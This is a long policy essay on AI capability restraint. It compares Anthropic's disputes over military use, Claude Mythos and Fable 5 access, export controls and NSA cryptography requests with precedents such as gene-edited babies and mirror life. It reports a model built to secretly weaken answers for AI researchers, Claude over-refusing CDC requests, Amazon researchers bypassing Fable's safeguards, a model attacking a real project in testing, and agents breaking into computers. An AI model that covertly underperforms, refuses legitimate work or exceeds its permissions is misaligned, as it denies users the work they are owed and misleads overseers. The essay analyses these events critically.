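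Her argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a model in a distant data centre, though a drone with a link still could. Searching purchased records is office work that suits a cloud model, so protection against surveillance has to come from the contract, OpenAI's staff and the law. Amodei complained that the law allows too much. In an internal memo that soon leaked, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

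If OpenAI described its deal accurately, the Pentagon let it keep more control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, while OpenAI's staff would be involved in the work. Officials seem unlikely to have accepted this if supplier control was their main worry. They more likely objected to Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin concluded, or to its refusal of a particular term, as Katsas concluded.

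### What refusing cost and earned

Many of the people who sided with Anthropic worked for its competitors. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that, on the day before the deadline, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on its Gemini models. Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier, but some of its staff apparently still held to it. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed a petition urging their companies to take Anthropic's position, and a group from both companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Because these employees supported a rival at some risk to their employers' sales, they are more convincing than the researchers who criticised xAI. They did not get what they asked for, although Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its deal.

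Consumers seemed to approve. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States soon after the label, though publicity may explain part of that. Business customers were more worried. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic about what the label might mean for them, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That estimate came from a party to the lawsuit, and the injunction prevented most of the loss. The government pointed out that Anthropic had grown in the spring. Lin replied that growth under the injunction did not show much about what would have happened without it.

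Google lost one contract over its refusal in 2018. The label that Hegseth gave Anthropic had previously gone to companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei, and Lin found that it stigmatized the company. But stigma in Price's sense requires an audience that shares the disapproval, and few outside the administration did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. Other parts of the government also kept dealing with the company. By April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its new Mythos model, though in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for nearly three weeks.

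Nobody can say how much of the harm to Anthropic came from the weapons refusal and how much from the surveillance one, because the Pentagon demanded an end to both in a single phrase. The courts also disagree about what the government punished. Before the deadline, a senior official promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand", a remark quoted by Scientific American that fits either account. If Lin is right, a company that refuses quietly risks only its contract, but if Katsas is right, a supplier could receive the same label for refusing a lawful use, however politely. Anthropic makes this its main warning in its petition for rehearing, arguing that the majority has turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

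### One model for permitted and forbidden work

Both refusals restrict uses of the model rather than its abilities. A model that can summarise a foreign general's messages can also summarise an American journalist's, and a model that recommends targets to an officer could send them directly to a weapon. Anthropic could not remove the abilities needed for the refused uses without removing the ones it was selling. No one in the dispute treated these abilities as shameful. Hegseth praised them, and Amodei boasted that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

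A rule against using a model for some purpose is hard to enforce if the model can still do it. The Pentagon had signed an agreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic couldn't see how it used Claude and so could not have detected a breach. OpenAI's arrangement lets the supplier see more, but it also brings the outside involvement that worried Michael. A company can also train the model to refuse, as Anthropic does to some extent, but the model may then refuse requests it should accept. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon's lawyers later cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

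Governments could settle the weapons question by changing what is lawful. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and still had no binding treaty after their decision of November 2026. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text, but governments disagree about whether it should be legally binding. A binding treaty would narrow what "all lawful uses" means for the countries that joined it, and the United States and Russia have both resisted one. The Trump administration was telling Anthropic to leave the limits to the law while opposing a stricter international law, though it could fairly answer that elected governments should also decide whether to accept treaties. Surveillance of Americans is a matter for Congress, where, as Amodei noted, members of both parties already object to the government buying personal records without a warrant.

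## Claude Mythos and who may hold strong hacking ability

Companies, governments and researchers have argued mostly about which customers may have strong hacking ability at all, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may do with a model. Withholding a model from the public for safety reasons was already a familiar practice by 2026, and many researchers distrusted it because of how OpenAI handled GPT-2 in 2019.

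That February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI said it was unsure of the decision but hoped to get researchers to discuss when not to publish.

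Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its model and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from checking the work. Newspapers wrote about a machine too dangerous to release, which gave OpenAI very good publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of donated computing. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

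The danger may have been imaginary, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Either way, people could do little with the time the delay gave them. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes once there is a fix. OpenAI borrowed this idea, but there was no comparable fix to protect the public from convincing spam.

Companies soon began withholding models as a normal business practice. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the model, and in 2023 it declined to disclose even GPT-4's size, citing both competition and safety. By then, a company that called its model too dangerous to share also seemed to be saying how good the model was. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it made a similar announcement.

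### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

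Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Unlike the public in 2019, these recipients could use the time to repair their software before attackers had a model as good.

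Even so, sceptics again accused Anthropic of hype. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who complained that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. In May, Insurance Journal published *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), though one person it quoted said the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use.

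Some outsiders were able to evaluate Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal, but they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos.

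Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but the partners were also spending far more on looking. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's announcement most emphasised the number of flaws found, which is weak evidence of a leap because earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. The claim about exploiting flaws is much better supported.

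The restriction was good advertising for a real ability, and the publicity alone doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Holding the model back also had a downside for Anthropic, since Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* estimates that a finished model waited more than two months for public release. But Anthropic chose who got access, and most of its launch partners were very large American companies that already had good security teams.

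### What Fable 5 would not do, and would not admit

On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable. If a request concerns hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers it, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the redirected requests would be harmless. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards without finding one, although the UK institute made progress towards one.

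Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* traces the outcry to a passage on page 13 of the system card, which said Fable would also give weaker answers to people building frontier language models and would not tell them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with poorer safeguards.

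Critics made two complaints, and Anthropic could fix one without addressing the other. The first was about deception. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is misaligned. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he said he had lost more trust over the secrecy than he would have over an open refusal. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

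The second complaint was that Anthropic trusted only itself. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, quoted by Futurism, took its message to be, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research." Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else would grow.

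Anthropic dealt with the first complaint in about a day. It apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limit visible. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, these requests go to the weaker model like the others. No law forced the change, but the researchers who complained, unlike most of xAI's critics, are people the company wants as customers and recruits.

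The second complaint still stands, and *Open platforms beat power plays* objects that Anthropic continues to deny AI researchers its latest capabilities. Anthropic can reply that it can supervise its own staff but not a rival's. However, the system card judged Mythos 5 to be well below the company's engineers and found no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress, so it is unclear how much a rival would have gained. If pace was the worry, Anthropic could have restricted itself too, such as by waiting before it let a new model assist its own research. Lambert suggested that Anthropic vet academics and nonprofit researchers and give them full access. Anthropic already did this for defenders of software, so it is hard to see why it could not do the same for researchers.

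### The June order

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, requiring Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including its competitors', could do the same. On this account, the government had withdrawn Fable over an ability that anyone could already get from other models.

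More than 100 security specialists agreed in substance. In an open letter on June 14, they asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the letter listed GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 among the models that could do what Fable had done. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could go on to run whole attacks by themselves.

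The signatories had an interest in keeping a useful tool, but they knew the subject well and had mocked Fable's strict safeguards days earlier. They did not deny that governments may intervene. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a group that helped draft the letter, accepts that states have a right to regulate and asks for a more transparent process.

The process was opaque. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not disclosed the order. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials feared Fable or were continuing their quarrel with Anthropic. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post, argues that the order punished the company that had put unusually strict limits on its own model. But officials had some reason for concern, because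 Anthropic had told them that this kind of model was dangerous without safeguards, and Amazon then got around a safeguard.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release.

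| Date in 2026 | Who could use the strongest hacking ability | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Glasswing partners, through Mythos 5 | Anthropic, working with the government |
| June 12 | No Mythos 5 customers | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic then suspended everyone |
| June 26 | A set of American organisations | The government approved their access |
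| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Anthropic |

Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Foreign Glasswing partners had no date for getting Mythos 5 back, because Anthropic was still discussing the timing with the US government. A bank or power company outside the United States now depended on US officials as well as Anthropic for access to the best defensive tool.

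### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some findings are dangerous even if nobody else has access to the model. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is now choosing new ones and needs to know which are sound.

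In December the labs were more guarded. They had told the American government about further weaknesses, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research. It wanted any later work to go through small teams in close contact with the agency. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger.

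On December 5 the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Two graduates copied GPT-2 within months, which supports this. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead also suggests that a restriction may not delay others for long. Seven months can be enough to repair a browser, but replacing the codes that banks, governments and phones rely on takes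 years. This is a reason to keep quiet about a particular weakness while people switch, and to keep looking for others, because a rival may find them first.

The NSA is also an awkward choice of supervisor. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) notes that documents leaked in 2013 showed the agency had pushed a flawed random-number generator into an American standard. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who tried to stop such interference in 2015, now expects AI to uncover any other hidden weaknesses. If the NSA knew of one, it would have a motive to keep research within teams it could watch. There is no evidence that this was its motive in December, and Freedom Bunker also relays a more ordinary one from Axios, that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. But outsiders cannot determine the motive if the agency and two companies hold all the evidence.

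### Conditions on holding it

None of these critics asked Anthropic to destroy Mythos. The security specialists wanted their access back, and the government gave it to American defenders first. Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would release the model broadly anyway, with the most powerful abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their willingness to publicize these abilities to potential investors suggests that they weren't ashamed of them.

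The current rule therefore allows a developer to build a model that hacks better than nearly any person if it gives the full version only to vetted users, blocks dangerous requests from everyone else and lets the American government examine it first. Since the dispute over Fable, researchers also expect a developer to tell users when it is limiting them. The NSA's request came closer to a ban because it applied to the research itself, though small teams could have continued.

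These conditions mainly control customers. Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. Vetting customers also does not restrain the model itself, which attacked a real software project during the UK institute's exercise in July. A rule against building such models would deal with both problems if every capable developer obeyed it. But Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's hacking skill comes from its general ability to write code and reason, so the rule would also have to stop companies from building models that are better at programming, which is what most of their customers are paying for.

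The remaining question is who sets the conditions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a law modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including hacking, and the government could block the release of any that failed. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic had reason to seek after its year with the Trump administration. Under such a law, a developer whose model was blocked could use published standards to contest the decision. For now, Anthropic decides which security teams qualify for its three tiers, and the government can overrule it with an order that is not made public.

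## Gene-edited babies and mirror life: capabilities biologists ruled out

Some writers on AI think nobody should build certain AI systems, whatever the safeguards, and they cite biology as a precedent. Biologists condemned He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Since 2024, many biologists have also agreed that nobody should create "mirror life", a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

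### The twins in Shenzhen

On November 25, 2018, just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced in a video that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited (Science News, *Chinese scientists raise ethical questions with first gene-edited babies*). The girls' father had HIV and their mother did not. He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that helps the virus enter cells. Because he edited the embryos at their earliest stage, the girls may pass the change on to their children.

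Shepherd and Ruwitch (2018) report in *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* that within two days Chinese officials and scientists had denounced He Jiankui, and a hospital linked to the work had suggested that the work's ethical approval was forged. China Daily's *Scientist under fire following claims of human genetic engineering* reports that 122 scientists signed a joint statement against him and that the National Health Commission demanded an investigation. On November 29 the organisers of the Hong Kong summit called the procedure irresponsible. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

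Scientists could react so quickly because they already had a rule. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers* (2018) notes that the first international summit on human gene editing, in 2015, had told researchers to wait for broad societal consensus before trying anything like this. The researchers who condemned GPT-4chan acknowledged that their field lacked such norms. Chinese scientists also had a reputation to protect, and complained in their open letter that the experiment had harmed biomedical research in China. That worry probably made their ethical objections more forceful, though it doesn't make them insincere.

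### Careless, or wrong in itself

Most objections to He Jiankui's experiment were to how he had conducted it. The steering committee of ARRIGE, an association for responsible genome editing, condemned him in its *Statement on the possible first gene-edited babies* for apparently acting without ethical review or official permission, and for exposing the girls to unnecessary risk. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment*, the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong said He Jiankui had experimented on people without first proving the method safe. The consent form described the project to the parents as work on an AIDS vaccine, so they may not have understood what they were agreeing to. The medical need was also slight, since clinics could already keep a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm.

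A more careful researcher could in principle have met all of these objections, but not the one UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had raised. The committee held that doctors may edit genes to treat or prevent disease, but that changing a patient's descendants would threaten the equal dignity of all human beings and "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). A safer procedure might even increase this threat, because more parents would want it.

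Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher in Seattle, wanted a ban for a more practical reason. In an email quoted by Michigan Public (2018), he wrote that there was "zero clinical rationale" for editing embryos to produce babies. His argument would weaken if someone found a serious disease that parents could avoid passing on only by editing embryos.

The summit's organisers thought the risks too great to permit clinical trials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), but KFF Health News' *‘Deeply Disturbed’ Scientists Call For Halt To Practice Of Gene-Editing Embryos* includes a report that they rejected a moratorium. The norm they defended was therefore narrower than the outcry suggested. Researchers in many countries may edit embryos in a dish but may not start a pregnancy with one. This rule restricts how edited embryos are used, and the organisers left open that it might change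 once the risks fell.

### He Jiankui returns to work

The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg summarises an interview that He Jiankui, now out of prison, gave to The New York Times. He lives in a government-backed research centre north of Beijing, where an unnamed sponsor provides him with a large flat and a bodyguard. The authorities have taken his passport, but he has resumed gene editing in a Beijing laboratory. He works only on mice and hopes to prevent Alzheimer's disease and a form of muscular dystrophy. He says that a government-funded medical academy in Shenzhen recently offered him a post.

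He Jiankui doesn't apologise, and says people weren't yet ready for what he did, but he also said that anyone who uses the technique to raise children's intelligence should go to prison. Benjamin Hurlbut, an academic who has known him for years, thinks China now regards him as a potential asset in its technological rivalry with the West.

Businesses have also become interested. Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur and his former wife, founded Manhattan Genomics in August 2025 to work on editing embryos. Dir.bg, another Bulgarian site, reports that it closed four months later after its founders fell out, and that Tie is now planning a second company, Origin Genomics, with a laboratory in New York. She promises complete openness and says the main obstacle is now regulatory approval rather than the technology. Openness would answer the complaint about secrecy but not UNESCO's complaint. Tie evidently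 doesn't expect advertising this goal to ruin her, but one company that quickly collapsed and another with few public details are thin evidence that investors agree.

The technique is also improving. In June 2026, researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage with base editing, a newer method that often works better than the original CRISPR. The method may make it possible to engineer embryos, according to *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026). Some scientists feared the work would "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). If editing becomes reliable, the summit organisers' reason for refusing trials will no longer apply, and anyone who still wants to forbid edited babies will need an argument like UNESCO's.

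### Mirror life and the people who changed their minds

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral: they come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses only one form of most of them, such as "left-handed" amino acids in proteins and "right-handed" nucleotides in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In isolation it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but the immune systems and microbes around it recognise molecules largely by shape, and might not recognise its molecules.

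In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund. They chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalls John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He also remembers that there was no immunologist in the room. In 2019 the NSF awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and public funders in China and Germany also paid for mirror biology.

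Kevin Esvelt of MIT was meanwhile studying the dangers of mirror life, with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford specialist in infectious disease, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists he knew, and none of them could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group tried to disprove the idea that mirror cells could be catastrophic. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the NSF grant.

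They failed, and in December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a separate 299-page technical report. They argue that a mirror bacterium could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside animals. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of organisms.

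"Confronting risks of mirror life" also explains why safeguards would not be enough. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error could undo that. Even if the dependence held, someone else could remove it fairly easily or copy the method to build a bacterium without it. The paper considers the benefits limited. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The paper concludes that nobody should create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary.

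The rule against creating mirror life restricts a capability, and it is clearer than any rule applied to He Jiankui. It could be overturned by new evidence but not by a promise to be careful.

Some biologists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond current science. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas puts them at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Others point out that some sugars on the surface of microbes already come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognise both. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, organisers of a conference on the subject concede that nobody could confirm some of the worst predictions without building the organism. But researchers can test how immune systems respond to individual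 mirror molecules, as Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is urging them to do.

### Two years of refusals

Two researchers wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. According to a report quoted in slides posted by the National Academies, "no one argued" at a recent conference that the benefits outweighed the risks.

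The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation then announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published its own refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called the risks of a self-replicating mirror organism "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

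The U.S. government went furthest in July. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, which a footnote places among the most dangerous kinds of experiment. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to apply similar oversight, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop everyone. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, which may matter because Amodei argued in January that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium.

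It's too early to say how strong the norm against creating mirror life is. The delegates who outlawed gas shells in 1899 gave up a weapon they didn't have, and mirror life doesn't exist yet either. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years. But some of the scientists who gave it up had already spent years on it, which makes their restraint better evidence of a norm than the delegates' was. Glass said he began to feel ill when he realised where two decades of his own work might lead.

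Some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a study by the research organisation RAND. The summary cautions that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or trust their own controls. No treaty forbids building a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which has Chinese and Western members, is still preparing its recommendations.

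### What made refusal possible, and whether AI has it

Biologists could clearly define the capabilities they were ruling out: implanting an edited embryo in a womb and making a mirror cell that copies itself. The steps leading up to a mirror cell are harder to classify. Adamala would stop short of building mirror ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build them because they could make useful drugs more efficiently. Even so, both know that these steps lead toward a mirror cell that can copy itself.

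AI has no equivalent end point. Models improve gradually, and Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with its general ability to write code. Campaigners for a treaty against superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, therefore have to choose a threshold. They could do this, as governments do with speed limits, but a developer just below the threshold would have good reason to dispute the measurement.

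Mirror biology was also a small field. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the *Science* warning, calls it a minor subfield without much funding, and Esvelt and Relman could reach many of the people who mattered by telephone or over dinner. Frontier AI meets this condition better than one might expect, since only a handful of companies can train the strongest models and their data centres are hard to hide. But those companies compete, and the best freely downloadable models, from China, are only some months behind, so a company that stopped alone might change little.

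Most mirror biologists depended on grants, so funders could end a project by declining to renew its grant. Journals had some power too, and critics of He Jiankui noted that no peer-reviewed journal had published his results. AI companies get their money from investment and sales, and can publish on their own websites, as OpenAI did with its 722 mathematical manuscripts. In biology, the embryo-editing companies would also use private money, which the American policy hardly covers.

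The comparison with AI is weakest on profit. The J. Craig Venter Institute writes in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it can think of no beneficial application for mirror bacteria. No one made a living selling them, and drug makers could produce mirror molecules without creating mirror life. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future company that promises to contain its mirror organisms and asks everyone to trust it, so he doesn't expect the lack of a market to last. Embryo editing has an obvious market among anxious parents, and entrepreneurs entered the field within seven years of the scandal. AI companies already have a huge market, and much of the research behind their products also helps them build stronger models.

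A supporter of the comparison can accept all this and still learn from mirror life. Scientists gave up an ambition because of an argument, before any accident, and some of those who had wanted it most led the way. AI researchers who fear their own work could do the same. It also helped that governments have little reason to race for a mirror bacterium, since it would probably kill its makers along with everyone else. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control think racing to build it is just as senseless. Officials who expect to control it think it would give them a decisive advantage over rivals, and the analogy will not persuade them until they change their minds about control.

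### Why He Jiankui went to prison and AI executives did not

Some AI safety advocates complain that the elite treated He Jiankui far more harshly than it treats AI companies, which the advocates believe are risking many more lives. He altered the genes of three children, and he lost his job, went to prison and lost his right to travel. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, and by December 2026 the company faced lawsuits and investigations, but nobody had gone to prison.

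Part of the difference is legal. Chinese prosecutors accused He Jiankui of deceiving medical authorities, and medicine has long had such authorities, whereas developers who trained AI models needed no licence or ethics committee approval. His victims were also identifiable children, while most of what the advocates fear has not happened. Like Yannic Kilcher, he was easy to punish because no government or large body of customers depended on him, and China became more forgiving when it began to see a use for him.

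Although none of this shows that the AI companies deserve their milder treatment, it suggests that stronger disapproval alone would not reproduce what happened in 2018, because He Jiankui's prison sentence relied on rules that China had made before the twins were born. The threat of prison could also discourage people from admitting what they have done, and both he and OpenAI publicised much of what outsiders criticise them for.

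## The campaign to make building superintelligence unacceptable

Campaigners who hope AI researchers will renounce a capability, as biologists renounced mirror life, have mostly chosen superintelligence. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

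Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories who agree on little else, including Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, an adviser to the Pope and five Nobel laureates. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 names at the launch. The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Most of them gave up little by signing, since they had never planned to build a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and they are more like the biologists who stopped pursuing mirror life, because their own research helped make today's AI possible.

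Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement's two conditions allow both readings. A developer could meet the first with safeguards good enough to convince scientists, so on its own it works like a very strict conduct rule. Only the second can make pursuing superintelligence illegitimate whatever the safeguards, because it would let the public refuse a system that every expert thought safe.

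### What Americans told the pollsters

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the statement to show that the public had not agreed to superintelligence being built. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults in the week before October 5. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who said never and 34% who would accept it once it was confirmed safe. The article discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher.

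Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got the number by subtracting from 100% the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. But the institute's full results, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), put 16% of adults in the group that accepts development, including those happy to leave it to normal business processes, and another 16% in an ambiguous group. The 95% therefore includes many people who would not stop companies from developing superintelligence.

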